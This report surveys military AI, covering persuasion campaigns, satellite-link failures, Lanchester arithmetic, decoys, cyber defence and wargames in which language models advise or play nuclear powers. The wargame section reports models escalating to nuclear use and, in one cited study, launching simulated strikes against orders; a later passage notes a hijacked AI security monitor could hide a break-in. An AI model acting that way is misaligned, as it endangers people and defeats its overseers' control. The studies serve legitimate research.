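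Newer models can also persuade people through conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, studied almost 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The same methods often made their claims less accurate. Persuasion training mattered more than model size, so a country with weaker models could use it to make up much of the difference.

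Persuasion is harder in real campaigns than in experiments, because the targets have not agreed to take part. If an article reaches a million people, but only one in 100 reads it carefully and one in five of those readers is persuaded, it changes 2,000 minds. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five covert campaigns that had used its models, including Russian, Chinese and Iranian ones. None rated above 2 on a six-level scale of how far a campaign had spread. Those campaigns used older models, and OpenAI has an interest in playing down the harm its products do, but the result is consistent with how hard it has long been to win an audience.

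Attackers can reach an audience by taking over a trusted channel. During the conflict between Israel and Iran, hackers probably made Iranian state television broadcast anti-government messages. Small Wars Journal found no sign that this meaningfully affected the conflict. Such effects are hard to measure because people who distrust their government may have done so before they saw the message.

The language models behind these influence campaigns can readily be used for other work. A model that writes convincing posts in Ukrainian can also translate intercepted calls or draft emails that trick soldiers into revealing their passwords. But a network of believable accounts and a loyal audience are much harder to move from one country or purpose to another.

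### What carries over

A lead in models carries over between domains better than a lead in adoption or in battlefield results. General models and data-processing software are the easiest to reuse. The same system can sort both drone video and satellite images. CSIS reports that AI has replaced 99% of the human labour in some of Ukraine's intelligence work on sound and text. Developers can also retrain a public model for a particular weapon, as Ukraine did, instead of building one from scratch.

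Training data carries over much less well, and it is most plentiful where weapons are cheap and battles are frequent. Ukraine recorded more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in a single year. It has made only a tiny fraction as many attacks on warships in its entire naval campaign. China has made one publicly known attempt to hit a missile from orbit. Simulations can fill some of the gap, but only if their designers already understand how the sea, sky or enemy behaves.

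Sensors and munitions are tied even more closely to their domains. A camera that can guide an FPV drone cannot detect a submerged submarine, and a factory that makes cheap quadcopters cannot easily switch to anti-satellite interceptors. Some parts, such as chips, radios and batteries, are useful in several domains, so a strong electronics industry gives a country a broader advantage than can be seen in any single battle.

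Skilled people are also slow to move between domains. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukraine's main lesson about drones was to train people early, because it could not shorten the training. A good drone pilot understands batteries, jamming and the habits of enemy infantry. Little of that knowledge would help a sonar operator, though both may learn to distrust software in the same way.

Success in one domain can help in another even when the technology behind it does not transfer. Ukraine's drone boats pushed Russian warships away, which helped the country export grain and pay for the war, though the boats did not improve its tanks or aircraft. States that coordinate well across domains may therefore gain more from a moderate AI lead than poorly coordinated states gain from better models.

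### How a shared network carries failure

The connections that spread an advantage between domains can also spread a failure. This happened to Ukraine in October 2026, when terminals for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection at high speed without warning. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the cutoff ranged from 72 to 161 kilometres per hour, depending on the unit and the type of drone.

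Speed limits on one satellite service disrupted several kinds of operation at once. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, Ukrainian units cancelled strikes and had trouble with reconnaissance and supply. Medium-range strike drones were hit especially hard because they need high speeds to take off. The limits also hampered the interceptors that protect cities far from the front. Drone boats depend on Starlink too, but they generally travel more slowly, so the limits probably affected them less.

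Some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds while flying at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, so they would have covered roughly 300 to 670 metres without a connection. Onboard AI guidance works over about that distance, so it could help a drone that had already locked on to its target. It would help less if the drone was still searching. Pilots who slowed down to keep the connection made their drones easier to shoot.

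There are conflicting accounts of the cause. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the US government controls any limits on Starshield, and administration officials denied ordering them. But two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had made no such request. Whoever was responsible, cutting the links required neither Russian jamming nor a flaw in Ukraine's AI.

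The failure was serious but did not cripple Ukraine's defences. The speed limit rose to 160 kilometres per hour within about two days, and some air defence units were intercepting around 80% of jet-powered drones later that month, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). In November, Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the restrictions had returned and were again hampering interceptions (Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026)).

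Independent backup links reduce this risk. Russia turned to mesh networks of drones after losing its own access to Starlink earlier in 2026. Ukraine can use fibre-optic cables for some short flights and onboard guidance for some long ones, but neither would replace everything Starshield does.

A shared AI model, like a shared satellite service, could fail for all its users at once. If one image-recognition model served satellites, drones and headquarters, an enemy that learned to fool it with a new kind of decoy could mislead all three. Commanders might grow more confident in the error because their sources matched. Forces can guard against this by checking important targets with different models and different kinds of sensor, but they would lose some of the speed and savings that made sharing attractive.

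### The six domains compared

| Domain | Main limit | What AI adds | Evidence from 2024 to 2026 | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Jamming and short cables | Guidance near the target | Hit odds up three- or four-fold | Vision software, after retuning |
| Sea | Long-distance links; faint underwater sounds | Better sorting of sonar data | A third of a fleet disabled or destroyed, with AI's share unclear | Tactics and some navigation software |
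| Air | Costly aircraft and few missiles | Uncrewed partners that handle routine flying | A successful test against a target drone; little combat evidence | Flight software, if aircraft share interfaces |
| Space | Orbits and the number of satellites | Faster tracking of moving targets | One reported interceptor test, result unknown | Data for every other domain |
| Cyber | Uncertain effects, secrecy and few experts | More expert-level work | Expert challenge scores up from near zero to 60% | Skill at finding flaws in any networked system |
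| Information | Attention and trust | Cheap text, translation and conversation | Strong effects in experiments, weak reach in known campaigns | Language models, but not audiences |

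## Numbers, concealment, command and cyber defence

In a RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) ask how AI could shift four contests that recur in every domain: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They conclude, in what they call a preliminary assessment, that the US military should look for uses of AI that draw on "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". The call for mass is awkward for the United States, which has long preferred small numbers of very expensive weapons.

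### 300 good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

The study compares quantity and quality using a law from the First World War by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. The law applies to a battle in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Each side loses units at a rate equal to the number of enemy units times their effectiveness, which is the number of opponents one unit destroys in a given time. If the two sides have R and G units, with effectiveness r and g, then dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

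*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that in Lanchester's model rR² − gG² stays constant throughout a battle, where R and G are the two sides' numbers and r and g are their effectiveness. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins. Numbers matter so much because an extra aircraft adds firepower and gives the enemy another target.

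Suppose 300 advanced aircraft meet 950 cheaper ones, and each advanced aircraft is nine times as effective. The advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the cheaper force has 950² = 902,500. The cheaper force wins with about 304 aircraft left (√92,500 ≈ 304), after losing 646 to destroy 300.

ScienceBlog's account of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, describes the better aircraft as killing nine opponents for each one lost. Under Lanchester's equations, that ratio holds only while the two sides have equal numbers. Here, with 300 better aircraft facing 950 cheaper ones, the cheaper force initially loses about 2.8 aircraft for each one it destroys (9 × 300 ÷ 950).

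If fighting strength rises with the square of numbers, a force facing aircraft nine times as effective needs three times as many to match them. Buying more of the weaker aircraft therefore saves money only if the better one costs more than three times as much. Burdette and colleagues estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. A winning force of 950 cheap aircraft would then cost as much as 202 expensive ones, about a third less than the 300 it defeated. With equal budgets, the cheaper force would start with 1,410 aircraft and have about 1,085 left after the battle.

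The two ratios describe different aircraft, however. The figure of nine comes from Germany's Me 262 jet, which in 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. Burdette and colleagues suggest that no side is likely to achieve a much higher ratio against a sophisticated opponent. A J-20 might be more or less than nine times as effective as a Valkyrie, but under the square law it would have to be more than 22 times as effective (4.7² ≈ 22) to justify its price.

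AI affects this contest mainly by making aircraft cheaper. An aircraft that flies itself needs no cockpit, ejection seat, life support or trained pilot. An air force could store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally. In the past, a side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall to beat better weapons. Cheap one-way attack drones can now be as accurate as expensive cruise missiles once were, a related change that Horowitz calls "precise mass".

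### When numbers stop winning

The square law assumes that all units can fight from the start, that they find new targets as soon as they destroy old ones, and that their effectiveness never changes. It leaves out retreat, reinforcements and running out of ammunition. Suppose the 950 aircraft arrive in two waves of 475. Their combined strength falls by half to 451,250, and the 300 better aircraft defeat both waves with about 200 left. Short range, a shortage of runways or jammed communications could split a cheap force in this way.

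In other kinds of battle, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. Lanchester thought this was true of ancient hand-to-hand fighting, and it is also true when both sides fire blindly into an area. Under this rule, the advanced force has a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700, so it would beat 950 cheap aircraft and even the 1,410 that the same money could buy.

MacKay adds a case that suits a small, advanced force surrounded by targets. Its crews always have something to shoot at, while most of their opponents cannot get into position to fire. Under MacKay's equations, the 950 cheap aircraft would have fallen to about 229 by the time the 300 better ones had fallen to 150. The better aircraft would then win even under the square law.

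Historical battles generally fit the square law poorly. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted a more general version to daily records from 1940. In the best fit, German losses rose with the number of German sorties, which suggests that more German aircraft gave the British more targets. The square law predicts that losses would instead rise with the number of British fighters in the air.

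If an expensive aircraft is nine times as effective as a cheap one and costs 4.7 times as much, the cheap aircraft win on equal budgets only if strength grows with numbers raised to a power above about 1.4. That power is 2 in the square law and 1 in the linear law. MacKay notes that researchers have found very different values for different battles, so the case for buying many cheap aircraft depends on tactics as well as price.

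Rich states can also buy both advanced aircraft and cheap drones. According to MacKay, a mixed force's strength is its average effectiveness times the square of its total number. Adding 300 cheap drones to the 300 advanced aircraft would give a force of 600 with an average effectiveness of 5 and a strength of 1.8 million. Spending the same money on about 64 extra advanced aircraft would raise the strength to only about 1.2 million. But this calculation assumes that the enemy spreads its fire evenly over both kinds, and an enemy that can tell them apart will probably shoot at the advanced aircraft first.

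Cheap precision weapons give poorer states a better chance against richer ones. Ruzic argues that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. That advantage shrinks if rich states start buying cheap weapons too, since they can afford far more of them. China is especially well placed to do so because its companies already make most of the world's commercial drones.

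Attackers benefit when they can send more weapons than the defender can stop. A base that can shoot down 40 drones in one raid may stop the first 40 and then be hit by the next 20. Small, expensive fleets are especially vulnerable. In 2026 an Iranian missile attack on an American base in the Gulf destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth about $300 million, leaving the United States with 15. Defenders can respond with cheap weapons, such as Ukraine's interceptor drones.

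### Decoys against sensors

Hiding can cancel an enemy's advantage in numbers. In MacKay's example, tanks spread along the edge of a wood can aim at the enemy, while the enemy has to fire into the whole area. If the same number of tanks spreads over twice the area, the enemy's fire is half as effective.

AI helps the side that is searching by comparing satellite images, radar and radio signals faster than people can. But Burdette and colleagues expect the fog of war to remain and perhaps thicken, because AI can also run deception. They call AI systems that do this "fog of war machines". Geist, who co-wrote the study, also uses the term, which appeared earlier in RAND's *Military Deception* (2019).

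A fog of war machine would be software that plans a whole campaign of deception. It could direct physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic, and schedule real movements for when no satellite is overhead. It might also reveal some real forces to confuse the enemy further. Armies have planned such deception by hand, as when the Allies invented phantom armies before D-Day, but success often depended on a few talented amateurs. Software could adjust the deception every day, within set limits on decoys and fuel.

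Suppose a country hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys. The enemy's software recognises 90% of the launchers but mistakes 10% of the decoys for launchers. It flags 18 of each, so the enemy wastes half the missiles it fires at them. If better decoys fool the software half the time, it flags 90 decoys along with the 18 launchers, and only one missile in six is aimed at a launcher.

The enemy could respond by adding a different kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, counting only the targets that both sensors flag leaves about 16 launchers and two decoys. The hider can then put heaters in the decoys so that both sensors make the same mistake, but this makes each decoy more expensive. Much of the contest depends on whether adding a sensor costs more than fooling one.

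Training software to spot fakes may not solve the problem, because the software needs examples of real signals to learn from. The 2019 article, first published by War on the Rocks, suggests that an army could add signs of forgery to its own genuine radio traffic. An enemy that had learned to ignore fakes might then ignore the real messages too.

### What the mathematics of data fusion proves

Burdette and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the fog of war to last. Data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one picture, is "NP-hard", meaning that no known method can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

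If a satellite takes three pictures of ten identical lorries moving around a region, software tracking each lorry has to decide which dot in one picture matches which dot in the next. There are about 13 trillion ways to link the dots across all three pictures ((10!)² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³). Well-known methods can find the best match between two pictures without trying every one, so a large number of possibilities does not by itself make the problem hard. With three or more pictures, however, the general problem is NP-hard.

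So more computing power cannot guarantee a correct picture of every battlefield. But the result concerns exact answers in the worst cases. Software can often find a good answer quickly, especially if the lorries keep to roads or differ in size. A commander who only needs to find three missile launchers does not have to identify every lorry. The hider's problem may be just as hard, since finding the best plan for hundreds of decoys also means choosing among an enormous number of combinations.

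A lack of information is a firmer limit. If a decoy and a launcher produce identical readings on every available sensor, even a superintelligent system cannot use those readings to tell them apart. It would need another look, a new sensor or some knowledge of how the enemy behaves.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the PLA already trains troops in "counter-AI warfare". The troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed an opponent false data, and flood its computers with noise. They also practise noticing when their own AI is wrong.

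Simple tricks can work alongside new machines. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) describes a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones dropped speakers behind Russian lines that played recorded Ukrainian voices. Dozens of ground robots then attacked from an unexpected direction, clearing mines and firing machine guns. Planning this deception did not require AI, so the attack is only weak evidence for fog-of-war machines.

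The 2026 war with Iran is better evidence that AI helps the side searching for targets, because American forces used it to help find and rank large numbers of them. But fixed targets such as bases and factories are much easier to find than mobile launchers, so the campaign does not settle whether AI helps searchers more than hiders. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that AI-aided air power still failed against Iran, which suggests that a country can find many targets without winning a war.

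Deception should help poorer states most when they defend their own territory, because they know the ground and can prepare positions. Decoys usually cost far less than satellites. Richer states can afford more kinds of sensor, but they waste more expensive missiles if the decoys work. Attackers find it harder to hide because they have to move, though they may need to fool the defender only about where and when they will strike.

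### Why local commanders still matter

AI could strengthen commanders at any level. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system assigned to draw up courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses, at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025. The Modern War Journal (2026), published at West Point, describes machines taking part at both ends of the chain of command, as unmanned systems at the front and as planning tools for senior staff. The result might be a single AI-assisted headquarters that directs everything, or swarms that make all their own decisions.

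Burdette and colleagues expect neither. They think mission command will survive because commanders lack information more than they lack the ability to think. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other does not. AI can help each use what it knows, but it does not automatically share that knowledge between them.

Suppose headquarters orders four drone teams to attack a bridge. One team sees that the bridge has already collapsed and that enemy lorries are fording the river nearby. If it has lost contact with headquarters, only that team can redirect its drones in time. But all four teams may spot the same command vehicle and attack it at once, when one drone would be enough. Headquarters could prevent this waste because it can see what every team is doing. If the teams are cut off, they need a rule agreed in advance, such as leaving each target to the nearest team.

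Better communications could reduce the need for local decisions. But if 1,000 drones each send video at 2 megabits per second, headquarters has to receive 2 gigabits per second, which is easy over a fibre-optic cable but very hard over jammed radio links. The drones could instead use onboard AI to pick out what matters and send short reports. The software would then determine what headquarters sees, and it might leave out the river crossing, even though it was important.

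Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor connections or none. These conditions make mission command more useful, but they also place greater demands on junior officers, who may have to decide alone whether the software's advice makes sense when they lose contact with headquarters. Daniels treats teaching troops to trust AI and use it responsibly as a separate challenge from buying it.

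Delegating authority to local commanders also has limits. Giving Ukrainian commanders more freedom would not have restored the Starshield links they lost in October 2026. Mission command works best when both people and weapons can operate without the network.

Rich states with many satellites can gain a lot from central control, but they lose more when an enemy breaks their network. A poorer state that expects jamming has good reason to train for local command from the start, provided its government trusts junior officers to decide. Attackers can plan more centrally because they choose when and where to begin, while defenders usually need more local freedom because they have to respond to surprises.

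### Safer code, but not yet

Attackers currently have an advantage in cyberspace because they may need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to reduce this advantage by helping developers write safer code. AI can also help prove mathematically that a program is free of certain kinds of error, which would remove many flaws at once.

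Safer code helps only modestly until very few flaws remain. Suppose a military network has 100 flaws, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker is almost certain to find at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). If safer code cuts the number of flaws to 10, that chance falls to about 40%. But if AI also triples the attacker's chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 80%, and the defender would have to cut the number of flaws to three to bring it back to about 40%.

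Who gets the best AI first also matters. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) considers access to AI separately from its capability, with cases ranging from tightly controlled systems to models that have spread widely. Whoever has early access to a strong model can find flaws before the other side has the same help, which lets a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them.

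The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude Mythos found many dangerous flaws in code that experts had studied for years. Developers can fix those flaws, but their customers also have to install the updates. If a company releases an update after seven days and a power station installs it 60 days later, an attacker who studies the update has up to 60 days to use the flaw.

Recent cases of AI-assisted spying and theft support the view that attackers gain in the short term. They do not yet test Burdette and colleagues' longer-term forecast, which depends on safer software replacing the old code that armies and power stations still use.

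Replacing that code could take a long time. The slow approval process that Kane and Chaudhry describe keeps safer software off Pentagon networks along with unsafe software. AI defences can also create new weaknesses. An attacker who takes control of an AI security monitor might gain access to everything the monitor can see and stop it from reporting the break-in.

Safer code would help some poor countries almost as much as rich ones, because software companies can send the same update everywhere. Countries that use old or unlicensed copies would benefit much less, and their power stations and hospitals could become easier targets than those of richer countries. States that use cyber attacks as a cheap way to reach stronger opponents would lose some of that ability as software flaws disappeared. They might therefore have a reason to attack sooner, before an update fixed the flaws they planned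 to use.

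## Escalation in wargames, experiments and crises

Nuclear-armed states have rarely fought each other directly, so there is little real-world evidence on whether military AI makes escalation more likely. Researchers have instead studied the question by having language models play national leaders and by testing how people respond to drones and to advice from machines.

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI could influence a decision to go to war. An automated system could start the fighting, for example by responding to a cyber attack, or software could advise the leaders who decide. Most of the experiments concern advice. They matter even if no government lets a model control weapons, because military staffs already use language models to draft plans.

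### Language models in simulated crises

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them crises. They put different countries in the same situations, asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

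The answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a staff that asks once will probably not see that advice, but a staff that asks five times has about a 67% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

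In tests by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may not be bias, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The researchers didn't put the questions to human experts, so their results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

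*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported far more violent results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

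The game's rules encouraged this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' moves, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession would usually have lost territory. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe but lesser step. A critique on the website LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices.

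A third experiment removed the danger of retaliation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could launch a nuclear attack on an opponent without nuclear weapons. The prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models recommended a launch in most runs, regardless of language and even when their side was already winning.

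GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to see how much the setting matters:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power for up to 40 turns | Tactical nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear power that loses if time runs out while it is behind | Tactical nuclear use in every game |
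| Touchent | Win against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

Some of the difference comes from the length of the games. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 33% of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). But length can't explain Touchent's result, which came from a single decision.

The goals that researchers give the models may explain more. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. When the AI players set their own goals, they found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But the players used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version was run only a few times.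 The players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after the first few strikes. Because deterrence depends on being believed, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and express their doubts in private.

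Touchent's other main result supports this explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it recommended a launch in 40% of English runs but in none of the 30 Japanese ones. In a separate test with the prompt kept in English, the model recommended a launch 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The rules and the goal were the same, so the difference probably comes from what the model learned from texts in each language. Most of the other models didn't show this effect.

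The choice of model also matters. In one of Payne's scenarios, a crisis over an ally, Claude and Gemini escalated quickly to threats of strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The goal, the training texts and the model all seem to affect the result, and no study has yet properly separated their effects. Officers should expect a model's advice to differ depending on whether they ask how to win a crisis or how to end it.

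These experiments provide little evidence of how human leaders would behave. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) directly compared models with humans by giving six models the same briefings and choices as student teams in four simulated crises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, and every model's actions became more severe. Part of the fall occurred because the scenario with the most agreement, a wildfire in the United States, had only one round and so raised only the first-round figures. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability even as they escalated, so an AI adviser's moderate tone is a poor guide to how risky its advice is.

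Older studies had similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few used nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that some newer models would launch a simulated nuclear strike against orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this.

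### Drones, crews and machine advice

People seem to respond more calmly to the loss of a machine than to the loss of a crew. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, military officers retaliated less after an enemy shot down a drone than after it shot down a crewed aircraft. A real crisis followed a similar course in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump approved retaliatory strikes but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

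Drones could make crises more frequent even if each drone flight is less likely to start one than a crewed flight. A government that expects a mild response may send a drone where it would never risk a pilot. Suppose a crewed flight near a rival's coast has a 2% chance of starting a serious crisis, and a drone flight has a 0.5% chance. If the government replaces its crewed flights with ten times as many drone flights, it should expect two and a half times as many crises.

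Payne cites experimental research by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system would carry it out, because people have less chance to back out. That would help a government deter an attack, but it would also make a false alarm much more dangerous.

Officers who get advice from software may trust it too much, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when it is good, which is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. According to Defense One, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public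 to follow the algorithm when it was wrong.

That is encouraging, but cadets answering a 12-minute survey may not respond as tired officers would in a war. Fewer than half of those invited completed it, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI. Kahn and colleagues also can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. They cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the software was consistently accurate, presumably because they stopped checking it.

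*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a more realistic test and more experienced participants. It ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of an AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to reject the system's advice, especially when a strike might kill many civilians. They rejected it less often when it came with an explanation.

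These results weaken the claim that soldiers blindly approve whatever a computer suggests. Kahn and colleagues also think that early reports of Israeli officers taking only seconds to approve AI-generated targets in Gaza were probably wrong. In their view, the number of targets depended on how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, a careful reviewer would make little difference, because the important decision came earlier, when someone chose how much uncertainty to accept.

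Rejecting a computer's correct advice can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under great stress, did not believe it. Explanations from the system might have helped the crew, but they could also make wrong advice more persuasive. None of these experiments tested heads of government, who would have far more at stake than a survey respondent and no practice at making such a decision.

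### India and Pakistan, May 2025

The conflict between India and Pakistan was a rare case of two nuclear-armed states fighting with aircraft, missiles, drones, hackers and propaganda at once. It began after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir on April 22, 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

Early on May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. India said the sites were militant camps and that it had deliberately avoided military bases, while Pakistan said the strikes killed civilians. In the large air battle that followed, aircraft fired long-range missiles without crossing the border. Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft and later raised the number to six. At the end of May, India's top general admitted losses but gave no number. In August, India's air force chief said India had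 shot down six Pakistani aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

Pakistani officials later told Reuters that they had built a kill chain linking sensors on land, in the air and in space. Their Chinese-made fighters could receive target data from a Swedish-made radar aircraft farther back, which let the fighters keep their own radars off. Indian officials said that faulty intelligence had led their pilots to underestimate the range of Pakistan's missiles. Both accounts come from interested parties, but they suggest that Pakistan's networked forces and India's misjudgment of missile range mattered at least as much as AI.

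Over the next two days the fighting shifted to drones. India said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, partly to learn about India's air defences. India used Israeli-made Harop drones, which can circle an area and dive on a radar, and said it had disabled an air defence system in Lahore.

Before dawn on May 10, India attacked Pakistani air bases with missiles. One of the bases, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired rockets and missiles at Indian bases. Its military announced a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, although the defence minister soon said that no such meeting had taken place. India may have wanted only to weaken Pakistan's air force, but its choice of target risked entanglement because Pakistan could not be sure at first whether its nuclear command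 was also under attack.

Cyber operations were numerous but did little damage. Police in Maharashtra, India, counted about 1.5 million attempted attacks by hacking groups and said only 150 succeeded. Claims that a Pakistani cyber attack had shut down 70% of India's power grid spread widely, but India denied them and there was no such blackout.

Disinformation probably affected more people. Indian television channels wrongly reported that their navy had attacked the port of Karachi. People on both sides passed off video game footage as combat. A fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and some Indian news outlets repeated it before fact-checkers exposed it. These stories could have made compromise harder by convincing each public that its side was winning easily, though they also let each government claim success when it stopped fighting.

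That fake video is among the clearest documented uses of AI in the conflict. An Indian general said in October 2025 that the army had also used AI software to combine intelligence and identify Pakistani equipment from its radio signals. He claimed 94% accuracy, which outsiders cannot check. Harops can find radars automatically, but they predate the current generation of AI. There is no public evidence that AI chose the main targets or made either government escalate.

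The fighting stopped on the afternoon of May 10, when the two armies' heads of operations agreed to a ceasefire over their hotline. Trump announced it first and took credit for American mediation. Pakistan thanked the United States, while India insisted it had dealt with Pakistan directly. American officials had called both sides. Each government could also tell its public that it had punished the other, which gave both less reason to continue.

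India and Pakistan kept talking and stopped fighting within four days, even with missiles landing near nuclear headquarters, which gives some grounds for optimism. Kempkey and colleagues are less reassured, because rival great powers now back the two countries for the first time. Outside powers pressed for a ceasefire in this crisis, but they might not do so in another if they were already in conflict with each other.

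The conflict between India and Pakistan also limits what one can conclude from drone wargames. Both countries could attack with drones without losing pilots, yet they moved on to missile attacks on air bases about two days later. Drones may have delayed that step or made it easier by exposing air defences. Leaders had hours to decide between rounds, so the conflict does not show what would happen if AI cut that time to minutes.

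### The record of cyber escalation

Cyber attacks between rival states have seldom escalated. A study from the Cato Institute, an American research institute that favours military restraint, examined 272 known cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 of them, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Responses were rarely more severe than the original attack.

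Only 11 of the 272 operations were followed by even a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker had also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. Most operations involved spying or brief disruption, and only about 15% tried to damage or destroy something. States may have responded mildly because they had suffered little harm.

A cyber attack sometimes lets a government respond without using force. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, a flood of internet traffic hit Turkish banks and government websites. The United States seems to have made a similar choice in 2019. After Trump called off strikes on Iran, American officials told reporters that the military had instead attacked Iranian computers that controlled missile launches.

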